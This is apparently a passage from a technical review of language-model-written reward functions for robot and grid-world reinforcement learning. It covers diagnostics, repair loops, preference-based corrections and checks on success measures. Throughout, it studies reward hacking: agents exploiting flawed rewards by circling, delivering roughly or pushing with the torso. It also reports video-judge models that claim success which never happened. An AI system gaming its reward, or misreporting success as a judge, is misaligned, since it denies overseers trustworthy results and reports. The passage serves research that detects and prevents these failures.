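Yuan and Huang could have run this test on their PickAndPlace rewards without training anything new. The policy trained on the refined reward succeeded in about half of its test episodes, so they had plenty of known successes to score. Scoring these with each of the three functions in the minimum would also have shown whether one function was failing to give the bonus. They don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear whether the minimum was wrong or only hard to learn from.

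Another test is to train the robot with only the success check as its reward. If the check is correct, this reward can't rank a failure above a success. *RDA* (2026), which describes an agent that designs rewards for simulated robots, includes this kind of baseline alongside hand-written dense rewards. If the robot learns from the success check but fails with the written reward, the written reward is at fault. If it fails with both, the written reward may or may not be wrong, because the success check may give reward too rarely for the robot to learn from it.

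### Combining the measurements

The success rate, the score of a known success and r together give a more reliable diagnosis than any one of them alone. In the table, "higher" means the known success scores higher than the trained policy's typical episode from the same start.

| Success rate | Correlation r | Known success scores | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low or negative | Lower | The reward ranks failure above success |
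| Low | Low or negative | Higher | Training is incomplete, perhaps because success earns only slightly more than a near miss |
| Low | High | Higher | The reward is aligned, but the robot can't learn from it with this algorithm and budget |
| Low | High | Lower | The reward favours a few easy successes, such as a block that starts at the target, and penalises the usual way of doing the task |
| Zero | Undefined | Lower | The reward ranks failure above success |
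| Zero | Undefined | Higher | The robot hasn't learned what the reward favours |
| High | High | About the same or lower | The reward and the training both work |
| High | Low | About the same or lower | The policy works, but some of its few failures may score too well |
| High | Any | Much higher | The policy works but could be faster or smoother |

DoorKey shows both kinds of failure. The reward for forward steps is wrong because it gives about 1.4 points for a solution and about 10 for walking in circles. The built-in sparse reward is aligned and gives 0.96 for a solution, but the trained agents couldn't learn from it in the time they had and averaged at most 0.023.

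The test could also show whether the single-shot Slide reward was wrong or only hard to learn from. If accurate shots score higher than the policy's usual near misses, the arm needed more training or a clearer incentive. If they score lower because they take longer, the reward is wrong, since it gives hurried misses a higher score.

Some reward-writing systems don't distinguish a wrong reward from one that can't be learned from. Eureka's standard feedback to the language model includes an instruction to rewrite the entire reward function if success rates are always near zero. Ma and colleagues wrote that instruction for a search that gives each candidate a fixed amount of training, where a reward that can't be learned from in that time is useless even if it is correct. An engineer who can change the algorithm or train for longer might throw away a good reward by following it.

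Wang and colleagues look for a high return combined with low success, and warn the language model when they find it. This check catches the agent that walks in circles, but it requires a value to compare the return with. An engineer who sees a return of 10 on DoorKey can tell that something is wrong only by knowing that a solution earns about 1.4.

### When a model judges video

A similar distinction appears when a model judges the robot directly instead of writing reward code. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to watch videos of a robot at work. At regular intervals, the model describes what has changed and gives a progress score from −100 to 100. The scaled score is the robot's only reward.

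In tests, the model judged videos of robots attempting 40 tasks, most of them in simulation and some on a real robot. The robots began with random movements and received no demonstrations or success labels. They reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, judged the videos and five when Google's Gemini did.

Schroeder and colleagues compare perceived success, the average of the highest progress scores that the model gave, with true success, which they measure separately. High perceived success with low true success indicates reward hacking, because the robot has found a behaviour that the model wrongly scores as progress. If both are low, the model has correctly scored the attempts as failures, but its scores haven't given the robot enough guidance to improve. They call this a signal-limited failure.

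The progress score has a fixed maximum, so it is easy to tell when perceived success is high. Reward code usually has no maximum, so a known success is useful as a reference point.

To find out why the scores were wrong, the researchers reviewed 100 recorded episodes by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Most failures were due to reward hacking when GPT-5 and Gemini were the judges, while most were signal-limited when SOLE-R1 was the judge.

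| Main cause of the wrong score | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Took a promising appearance for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported success that hadn't happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

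If the 100 episodes were divided evenly among the four models, each column is based on about 25 episodes, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 9% and 42% in reports of false success is large. Missed events and unclear views account for 63% of SOLE-R1's errors, compared with 25% of GPT-5's.

SOLE-R1 tends to give a low score when it is unclear whether the robot has grasped an object or fully inserted it. This makes the score harder to exploit, but it also withholds reward for near misses, which a robot may need to learn from before it can complete the task. In the signal-limited failures, robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept adjusting their grip, and the score stayed low throughout.

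The reward in a signal-limited failure may still be misaligned. Schroeder and colleagues also compared the model's scores with the true reward along each episode, and the correlation was low in many of these failures. The scores were often too flat or noisy to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. Longer training may not help with such a reward, though it might with one that ranks attempts correctly but gives the robot little to learn from early on.

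Changes to the model's training shifted the balance between the two kinds of failure. When the researchers trained it to give scores without describing what it saw, the scores became flatter and more failures were signal-limited. When they removed real failed attempts from its training videos, reward hacking increased. The model had seen few examples of a robot almost succeeding, so a gripper could earn credit for hovering beside a handle without pulling it.

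## Repairing a reward after a failed run

An engineer who has found a fault in a reward can edit the code by hand or give the training results to the language model and ask for a new version. Wang and colleagues automated the second option for MiniGrid puzzles. They also ran control experiments that show which parts of the procedure help, and several of these weaken their main result.

### Rewriting after short training runs

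Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and the procedure went as follows:

1. Haiku writes a reward function from a description of the task, and a program checks that the code runs.
2. PPO trains an agent on it for 500 episodes. This is a probe run, a short training run made only to judge the reward.
3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the procedure skips to step 5.
4. Otherwise, Haiku receives its old code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings from a few fixed rules, and writes a new version. Steps 2 to 4 can run three times.
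5. PPO trains a new agent from scratch for 3,000 episodes on the latest version.

The high-return rule flags possible reward hacking when the mean reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. The weak-shaping rule flags bonuses that may be too small when both numbers are below 0.1. Another rule checks for stalled learning, but it needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applies to a 500-episode probe run.

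The DoorKey reward that led an agent to walk in circles triggers the high-return rule. The built-in sparse reward, which agents rarely earned, would trigger the weak-shaping rule. A reward that gives 0.3 points per episode and results in a 5% success rate triggers neither rule.

The procedure never returns to an earlier version. The third rewrite goes into full training without its own probe run, so the final agent trains on it even if it is worse than the version before it.

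### A repair on DoorKey

Wang and colleagues show one repair in detail. It starts from the draft DoorKey reward that gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key.

| Version | Success rate | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 29% in the probe run | One-time bonuses for the key and the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key |
| First rewrite | 67% in the probe run | Drops the holding bonus and rewards the agent for getting further right than before |
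| Second rewrite | 78% in the probe run | Raises the key and door bonuses to 0.5 and adds more bonuses for exploring |
| Third rewrite | 99% after full training | Drops the exploration bonuses and penalises long periods without movement |

The last figure follows six times as much training as the others, so some of the rise from 78% to 99% may be due to the extra training rather than the third rewrite.

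Under the published thresholds, no rule would have given a warning during this repair. The lowest success rate was 29%, and the high-return rule applies only below 20%. Haiku removed the holding bonus anyway, probably because every rewrite request also included a fixed list of common mistakes that began with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

### Results on the puzzles

Each figure below is the average success rate over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation. Every run had its own reward code and its own random starting point for training.

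| Puzzle | Built-in reward | Single-shot reward | Refined reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% ± 1.1 | 58.3% ± 47.3 | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 100% ± 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% ± 5.3 | 31.2% ± 37.1 | 86.7% ± 28.5 | 29.2% ± 17.8 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% ± 0.3 | 15.8% ± 7.8 | 24.3% ± 10.3 | 18.9% ± 5.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4% ± 23.7 | 38.2% ± 19.3 | 54.4% ± 13.7 | 63.1% ± 15.6 |

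In UnlockPickup, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and pick up a box. Refinement helped there too, but most attempts still failed. In LavaGap, refinement recovered only part of the performance lost with the single-shot rewards, and agents with the built-in reward still did better. On two harder puzzles, none of the rewards led to a success rate above 1%.

The probe runs raise the total to as many as 4,500 episodes, 50% more than one full run. Agents trained with single-shot rewards for 4,500 episodes reached 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor. Longer training therefore explains none of the gain on DoorKey, but it could explain more than 20 of the 55 points gained on KeyCorridor.

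### Which part of the feedback helps

Haiku had received both numbers and advice, so Wang and colleagues also tested it with advice removed. In one control, Haiku received only the success rate, the mean reward and a request to improve the function. In another, it was also given the fixed list of common mistakes, but not the warnings from the rules.

| Feedback to Haiku | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
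|---|---|---|
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Numbers and list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

With numbers alone, three rewrites did not improve on the built-in reward in KeyCorridor. The list closed much of the gap. The remaining differences, 10 and 16 points, are too small to distinguish from chance with ten runs. On DoorKey, the whole difference comes from one run without warnings, which ended at 1% success, while the other nine averaged about 97%.

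The list doesn't depend on training results, so an engineer can include it in the first prompt. Wang and colleagues did this in their fuller prompt, which also described the environment in detail. They compared each first draft with the model's rewritten version.

| Model | Puzzle | First draft | After rewriting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 |
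| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 |

Five of the six changes are positive, but none is statistically significant, even before correcting for the six comparisons. The strongest case is Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. If rewriting made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight (2 × ½⁴ = 0.125).

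Rewriting may still help, since ten runs are too few to detect a moderate gain when success rates vary this much. For Haiku on KeyCorridor, the data are consistent with anything from a 40-point loss to a 30-point gain. DeepSeek's drafts for DoorKey had nothing to repair, but the procedure rewrote them anyway because 500 episodes weren't enough for the agents to reach 95%. Only two of the 60 runs in this comparison stopped early.

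### Picking the best of several drafts

An engineer can also ask for several drafts and keep the best, instead of rewriting one. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write three independent drafts, tested each in a 500-episode probe run, and trained fully on the best one. This took the same number of episodes as rewriting and reached 92.3% on DoorKey, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup. Rewriting did better on the first two and equally well on the third, but the differences could be due to chance.

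Simple arithmetic predicts most of that result. Single-shot rewards for DoorKey mostly work nearly every time or hardly ever, and the average success rate of 58.3% suggests that a little under six drafts in ten work. The chance that at least one of three works is then

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ = 0.93,

which is almost exactly what selection achieved. For KeyCorridor, the same sum gives 0.67, somewhat above the measured 60.1%.

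Another control combined selection with rewriting, like a very small version of Eureka's search. Haiku wrote two drafts and revised the better one twice, with only numbers as feedback. The best of the four functions was then used for full training. With the fuller prompt and the same budget, this reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for rewriting with warnings. Those differences could also be chance, but they give no reason to prefer the warnings. Selection also protects against a bad last rewrite, because an earlier version can still be chosen.

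### Reward code or training luck

Rewriting can help only to the extent that results depend on the reward code. Let J be an agent's final success rate and f the reward function it trained on. The variance of J splits into two parts:

Var(J) = Var(E[J | f]) + E(Var[J | f]).

The first part comes from differences between reward functions, after averaging over training runs. The second comes from differences between training runs on the same function. To estimate both, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on each of the 25 combinations of five reward functions and five random starting points. They did this for two tasks, Reacher, which uses a simulated arm with two joints, and Hopper, which uses a one-legged hopping robot.

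| Task | Reward code | Training luck | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder includes cases where a reward works from some starting points but not others. The estimates are rough because there are so few functions and starting points. The reward code's share could be anywhere from 66% to 100% on DoorKey, and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor.

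On DoorKey, a failed run almost certainly means a bad reward draft, so replacing the draft makes sense. On a task like Hopper, the same reward may do much better on a second run, so an engineer who rewrites it after one poor run may be discarding good code. Repeating the run first would be better.

If the reward code accounts for a large share of the variation in success rate, that doesn't favour rewriting over selection, because both get rid of bad drafts. It also doesn't show whether a good draft exists. If every draft fails, the success rate hardly varies.

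### When a diagnosis misfires

The high-return rule can wrongly flag partial progress as reward hacking. Suppose a reward for KeyCorridor gives 0.5 once for finding the key and 0.5 once for opening the door. An agent that usually does both but rarely picks up the object behind the door earns about 1 point with a success rate below 20%. This triggers a warning even though the agent is most of the way to a solution, and the language model may respond by cutting the bonuses that got the agent that far.

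Comparing the agent's return with what a known success would earn avoids this. Here a success would earn more than the agent's 1 point, so the ranking is correct.

Wang and colleagues found signs of such false alarms when they removed one rule at a time and repeated the procedure with three runs per puzzle. Without the high-return rule, success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor but only from 93% to 95% on DoorKey. They suggest switching the rule off, or raising its cutoff, when a probe run shows useful progress despite few successes.

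However, removing the stalled-learning rule, which can't give a warning after only 500 episodes, lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. If a change with no possible effect can move the result by 53 points, a rise of 29 points isn't good evidence about the high-return rule. The other control experiments show the same instability. Each included some runs of the standard procedure for comparison:

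| Experiment | Number of runs | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 10 | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Removing rules | 3 | 93% | 71% |
| Changing the rules' reward thresholds | up to 5 | 94.2% | 53.2% |
| Changing the 20% success limit | up to 5 | 94.8% | 35.4% |
| Changing the length of the probe run | 3 | 100% | 40% |
| Removing event messages | 5 | 96.6% | 55.2% |

The procedure gives much the same result on DoorKey every time. On KeyCorridor, every repetition was below the main result of 86.7%, most of them far below, so that figure probably overstates what the procedure usually achieves there.

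The result on KeyCorridor was 55.2% with the environment's messages about events such as picking up a key, and 86.8% without them. After reading the code, Wang and colleagues suspect that the messages led Haiku to write overly specific rewards, though on this puzzle a difference of 32 points could also be luck.

### Walking robots and reaching arms

The false alarm was clear in two tasks where simulated robots learn to move forward as fast as they can. These tasks have no success check, so the program recorded a success rate of zero, while the mean reward was around 2,000. The high-return rule therefore triggered a reward-hacking warning after every probe run, and Haiku kept removing reward terms that had been helping the robot.

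Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with two that use only the return. One warns if the return in the second half of the probe run is less than 90% of the return in the first half, and the other warns if it has changed by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but the robots didn't clearly improve. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the average return was 2,215 with the new rules, 2,040 with the faulty one and 2,190 with single-shot rewards, with standard deviations of 400 to 700.

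On Hopper, the new rules gave a return of 472. Agents trained on the built-in reward for 1,600 episodes, the same total as the original procedure including its probe runs, reached 882, so the problem on Hopper was too little training rather than a poor reward.

The two arm tasks are closer to the problems robotics engineers face, although the arm only has to move its tip to within 5 cm of a target and doesn't handle an object.

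| Task | Built-in reward | Single-shot reward | Refined reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, two joints | 65.0% ± 7.6 | 77.0% ± 4.1 | 73.7% ± 6.5 | 75.4% ± 6.6 |
| FetchReach, seven joints | 6.5% ± 2.4 | 7.5% ± 2.6 | 12.8% ± 8.0 | 8.0% ± 3.4 |

On Reacher, the first draft was as good as a hand-written reward, and rewriting it didn't help. On FetchReach, refinement did better, but the arm still missed the target in about seven out of eight attempts. Even the hand-written reward reached only 8% success, which suggests that the reward wasn't the main obstacle. If these episodes last 50 steps, as in the other Fetch tasks, 3,000 episodes amount to 150,000 steps, and PPO with the settings used here updates its policy only about 73 times over those steps.

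### More informative feedback for robots

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that different failures can produce the same success rate and mean reward, so these numbers are little help in working out what a robot did wrong. Their system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to diagnose failures from video. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, evaluates several episodes from each trained policy, and gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 with a written reason. RDA keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score and uses the reasons to rewrite it.

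In one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards kicked or threw it there instead. A success rate can't reveal that fault, but the model can use a written comment that the robot throws the package to work out what to change. RDA's policy pushed the package as instructed. RDA was also the only method to solve the hardest of 12 tabletop tasks, plugging in a charger.

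On some other tasks, RDA's success rate was lower than Eureka's. Lee and colleagues argue that their contribution is closer adherence to the instructions, but they used a vision-language model both in the search and to grade that adherence, so both steps may miss the same errors.

Showing the model its old code can also be a problem, because the model may keep making small changes to a poor design. In a search on 20 simulated robot-hand tasks, *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) withheld most of the code when the best policy's success rate was below a threshold. The model then had to base the reward on different variables. A running table showed how often earlier rewards had used each variable and how much success had followed.

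The method beat Eureka on nine tasks, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six. Heng and colleagues attribute the six worse results to thresholds that were too high, which made the model keep choosing new variables when it should have been improving the formula. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1 on two of the six tasks, the method scored slightly higher than Eureka on both (0.54 against 0.50, and 1 against 0.96).

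### Learning a correction from preferences

All the repairs so far need an automatic measure of how well the robot did. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) lists this requirement as a common limitation of existing methods, along with the need for human feedback. Human feedback is the obvious substitute when nobody can write a success check, because a person can often tell which of two episodes is better without being able to write the reason as code.

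Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct an existing reward. They studied rewards written by people, but the method would work in the same way on code from a language model. The repaired reward is

r_new(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. The method assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

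1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two episodes under the true reward. Training adjusts g until the repaired reward makes the person's actual choices likely.

In the block task, for example, the dense reward scored a late success at −9.4 and a near miss at −6.6, which implies only a 6% chance that a person would prefer the success. If people prefer the success, g has to reverse the order, either by raising the success's score or by lowering the near miss's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the score of the worse episode, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. Lowering the near miss's score by 4 points raises the predicted chance that a person would prefer the success to 77%. The method also keeps g close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly.

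Taking reward away can discourage a robot from making progress on the task. In the near miss, the arm held the block 6 cm from the target for 30 steps. If g spread its 4-point deduction evenly over those steps, each would score −0.19, slightly less than a step with the block 18 cm away. The robot would then have less reason to bring the block close, which it must do to succeed. Further comparisons could correct this if they include episodes at both distances.

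The choice of episodes to compare mattered as much as the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare episodes from the current policy with episodes from a reference policy, which doesn't have to perform well. *Residual Reward Models*, an earlier method they used as a baseline, also learns a correction but compares episodes from the current policy with each other.

A small grid world shows why that can fail. The agent has to water tomatoes by visiting them, but the original reward also goes up when the agent stands at a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. With the baseline method, the first policy went straight to the sprinkler and passed a few tomatoes on the way. People would prefer the episodes that passed more of them, so the correction raised the reward for those few tiles. The next policy went back to the same tiles, and the agent never explored the other half of the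 grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that exploiting a flawed reward doesn't necessarily produce useful exploration.

The same would happen with the forward-step reward in DoorKey. If every episode shows an agent walking in circles, comparing the episodes cannot produce a correction that rewards picking up the key. The engineer has to add episodes in which the agent does something else.

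The earlier method can still work on robots. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports three sets of manipulation experiments in which policies on a real robot reached high success rates faster than they did with the method the paper builds on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the original rewards in those tasks already led to real progress, so the policies visited useful states.

Their own tests covered the tomato grid and simulations of traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy, with three training runs each. After two rounds of corrections, their method beat every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. None of the tasks involved a robot arm, though, and a program made the comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors.

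It also made many comparisons. In the grid and traffic tasks, each round paired each of 19 episodes from one policy with each of 19 from the other, for 361 comparisons. The pandemic task had 6,241 per round. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about an hour for each round of the grid and traffic tasks and more than 17 hours for each round of the pandemic task.

### Choosing a repair and paying for it

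The costs below count one full-length training run as one run and leave out the final run that follows every repair.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try first | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| The code misreads a variable or an action | Describe the interface fully and ask for a new draft | None |
| A success scores barely more than a near miss | Add a bonus for each step at the target, if episodes have a fixed length | None |
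| A repeated bonus is worth more than finishing | Give the bonus once, or have the model rewrite the code with a list of common mistakes | None by hand, half a run for three probe runs |
| Some drafts work and others fail | Test three drafts briefly and keep the best | Half a run |
| The reward is aligned, but the robot hasn't learned from it | Keep the reward and repeat the run, train for longer or change the algorithm | One run or more |
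| Nobody can write a success check | Learn a correction from comparisons | One run per round |

If a partly working policy already exists, weak KL regularisation towards it is another option for an aligned reward. A novelty bonus is less dependable. Wang and colleagues tried random network distillation, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a second network can't yet predict. On the small DoorKey grid, agents succeeded every time with a weak bonus and 15% of the time with one ten times as strong. On the 8×8 grid, agents succeeded no more than 1% of the time with any of the three bonus strengths tried.

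Calls to the language model are a minor expense. Wang and colleagues estimate that the calls for their comparison of three models cost $9.49. Training is the main expense, especially for robots. Heng and colleagues' search used 80 training runs per task, each half the length of the final one, which is equivalent to 40 full-length runs.

Shorter probe runs require less training but can give misleading results. When Wang and colleagues cut the DoorKey probe runs from 500 episodes to 300, one of three repairs ended with a reward under which the agent never succeeded. A robot arm may need far more than 500 episodes before it first grasps a block, and until then a probe run's success rate can't distinguish a good reward from a bad one.

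## Checking the success measure itself

The success check is also a proxy. In the block task, it tests only whether the block is within 5 cm of the target, so it gives the same result whether the arm lowered the block gently or slammed it down. A reward can therefore correlate almost perfectly with the success check while training the robot to work in a way nobody wants.

### Rough successes

In a single attempt, GPT-4o wrote a reward for PickAndPlace that gives 1 for every step the block is at the target, so a robot that delivers the block sooner earns more. Three invented episodes show the effect. In the two where the robot delivers the block, the block is on average 20 cm from the target until it arrives.

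| Episode | Block arrives after | Return | Success check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | 25 steps | +20 | yes |
| Rough delivery | 15 steps | +32 | yes |
| Block stays 30 cm away | never | −15 | no |

If the three kinds of episode are equally common, the correlation r between return and success is 0.97. But the rough delivery earns 12 points more than the careful one, so training pushes the arm towards rough delivery.

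Yuan and Huang measured roughness in two ways. A step counts as an action violation if

‖aₜ‖ > τₐ,

where aₜ is the action at step t and τₐ a fixed limit. It counts as a jerk violation if

‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖ > τⱼ,

which picks out sudden changes from one action to the next. Both measures describe only the commands that the policy sends to the arm. Their report doesn't give the two limits. Each cell below shows the success rate, then the share of steps with an action violation and the share with a jerk violation.

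| Training reward | PickAndPlace | Slide |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot reward | 37%, 34.1%, 31.8% | 14%, 15.6%, 8.8% |
| Refined reward | 52%, 15.5%, 24.4% | 64%, 11.9%, 14.3% |
| KL regularisation, β = 0.01 | 93%, 23.3%, 57.5% | 58%, 2.2%, 9.9% |
| Minimum of three rewards | 4%, 6.4%, 0.0% | 52%, 7.1%, 9.5% |
| Penalties, weight 1 | 3%, 59.2%, 0.1% | 62%, 2.9%, 4.8% |

On PickAndPlace, the policy with the highest success rate was also the jerkiest. KL regularisation raised jerk violations from 24.4% to 57.5% of steps, or from about 12 to about 29 sudden changes in a 50-step episode. In the videos, the arm made larger corrections and moved faster as it approached the block. An engineer who chose by success rate alone would pick this policy and might not notice the jerks until a real arm started to shake.

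In Slide, smoother movement came with only a small drop in success. Penalties with a weight of 1 cut action violations from 11.9% to 2.9% and jerk violations from 14.3% to 4.8%, while success fell from 64% to 62%. However, the two violation rates measure the same quantities that the penalties targeted, so they show that training reduced those quantities, but not that the arm became gentler in other ways.

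A low violation rate can also mean that the robot hardly does anything. The policy trained on the minimum of three rewards had no jerk violations on PickAndPlace but succeeded only 4% of the time. Calculating violation rates over successful episodes alone would make policies easier to compare.

Neither rate measures what happens to the block. Yuan and Huang treated it as fragile, but they recorded no forces, torques or collisions. An arm that presses the block into the table with a steady, moderate command may stay within both limits, but a good grasp may break the jerk limit, because closing the fingers can change the fourth number of the action from 1 to −1 in a single step. They also recorded drops, slams onto the table and the block's speed, which are closer to what the owner of a fragile object would care about, but they left those results out.

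### A slower runner that people preferred

Some goals are hard to reduce to a check. Eureka's task score F for a running humanoid counts only distance, so a fast, unsteady run scores higher than a slower, steadier one. Ma and colleagues had 20 users compare the runner from the ordinary search with one shaped by written human feedback. Most preferred the second, even though it was slower.

Ranking the two runners by F would have put the runner that fewer people preferred first. But the study covers only one task and one pair of runners, so it can't show how often a task score conflicts with people's preferences.

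### Judging the attempt from video

Lee and colleagues designed RDA to correct policies that reach the goal in unwanted ways. GPT-5 reviews videos of three attempts by each policy and scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and RDA then rewrites the reward. GPT-5 can also reword a subtask if its wording was too loose.

In the package task, the instruction also tells the humanoid to stand behind the package and keep contact while pushing it. An early policy leaned on the box with its torso. GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face" at 0.5 and changed the reward to

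forward reward = speed term × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact).

Because of the minimum, pushing with the torso or with one hand now earns little reward. RDA reached a 100% success rate on this task by the second round, so after that the success rate couldn't guide further improvement. The policy's behaviour still changed a good deal, and a separate rating of how well it followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. The same rating was 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written dense reward.

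GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave those ratings. It rated five videos of each trained policy four times each, on a scale from 1 to 5, and saw only the video and the instruction. Lee and colleagues call the result the alignment rate, but it measures the policy's behaviour, not whether a reward ranks successes above failures. It appears in the table as the instruction rating.

| Reward | Tabletop success | Tabletop instruction rating | Humanoid success | Humanoid instruction rating |
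|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Human-written, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Success check alone | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The tabletop columns are averages over 12 tasks, and the humanoid columns are averages over four. For the human-written reward on the humanoid tasks, the paper's text gives 0.08 and 0.25, but its chart shows 0.05 and 0.16. Both pairs are far below the other two methods' results.

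On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies reached the goal more often, and RDA's were rated better at following the instruction. The difference in success is small because, with four tasks and three training runs each, a single run changing from complete failure to complete success would move the average by 0.08. The gap in ratings is larger, but each method did better on the measure closer to the one that had guided its search.

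A test by Lee and colleagues provides better evidence for video feedback. They added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the package and charger tasks. Reusing the best policy of the previous round raised success from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding the video analysis raised it to 0.83, and the instruction rating went from 0.35 to 0.82. The benchmark's code determined which episodes succeeded, so a lenient video judge can't explain the rise in success.

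The ratings are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues write that they divide the average score by 5 to put it on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible score is 1, so no policy could get less than 0.2, yet several plotted values are lower. If they instead converted a score of 1 to 0 and a score of 5 to 1, RDA's 0.70 would mean an average score of 3.8, just below "mostly correct", and Eureka's 0.47 would mean 2.9, or "partially correct". They report no comparison with human ratings.

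Video also doesn't replace the success check. In one printed example, the box came to rest very close to the target and GPT-5 gave the final subtask half marks, but the success bonus never triggered. Code can easily measure small position errors that are hard to see on video, while video clearly shows behavior such as leaning on a box, which is easy to leave out of the code.

### When nobody has written a check

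Eureka needs the success measure F before it can start. LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, uses a language model to work out the measure from a description of the robot and the goal. The system trains a policy on each candidate reward and saves the observations and actions as a table. One model then describes what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement. Another writes code to calculate it and rank the candidates. The system repeats these two steps to get three separate analysers, which vote on the best candidate in each round.

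The vote protects against an odd choice by one analyser, but not against a mistake they all make. Suppose that each analyser prefers the worse of two rewards 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10% of cases. If all three misread the same ambiguous sentence in the description, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just like a single analyser. LEARN-Opt's three analysers use the same language model and the same description, so some shared errors are likely.

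Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks and graded the results with human-written measures. Only Eureka could use those measures during its search, yet the best of LEARN-Opt's ten rewards was comparable to Eureka's best or better. The difference was largest on the cabinet-opening task, where Eureka failed almost completely.

The average over all ten searches was worse than the original hand-written reward on every task, for both systems. A user therefore has to run several searches and pick the best result, and this comparison used the human-written measures to pick it. Someone without such a measure would have to trust the model's own ranking or watch the robots.

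A success measure derived from a task description also omits whatever the description omits. The humanoid's task in Eureka was to run forward as fast as possible, and the human-written measure was average forward speed. A model could reproduce that measure exactly and still give the higher score to the gait that Eureka's users liked less.

### How accurate are model-written checks?

*SEES* (2026) compares model-written success checks with official ones. It describes a system that finds the step of a long kitchen task at which a robot policy fails most often, then trains the policy on that step. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, writes a success check for each step, and the check also provides a sparse reward of 1 at the first confirmed success. The model receives the instruction, the object names and documentation for the simulator's query functions, but not the official check.

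The comparison used 900 recorded attempts, 50 on each of 18 short tasks. Both checks judged every moment of every attempt, which gave four figures:

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | 97.8% | Share of individual moments on which the two checks agree |
| Recall | 96.4% | Share of officially successful moments that the written check also accepts |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.2% | Average of the agreement on successful moments and on unsuccessful ones |
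| Episode agreement | 95.9% | Share of whole attempts with the same final verdict |

Frame accuracy can look good for a poor check, because a check that always answers "no" agrees with the official one at every unsuccessful moment. Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It also reveals the direction of the errors. If agreement was 96.4% on successful moments and the average of the two is 98.2%, agreement on unsuccessful moments must have been

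2 × 98.2% − 96.4% = 100.0%,

give or take rounding. Almost all the mistakes were therefore successes that the written check missed. That is the safer kind of error for a reward, since it withholds some earned reward but seldom gives any for failure.

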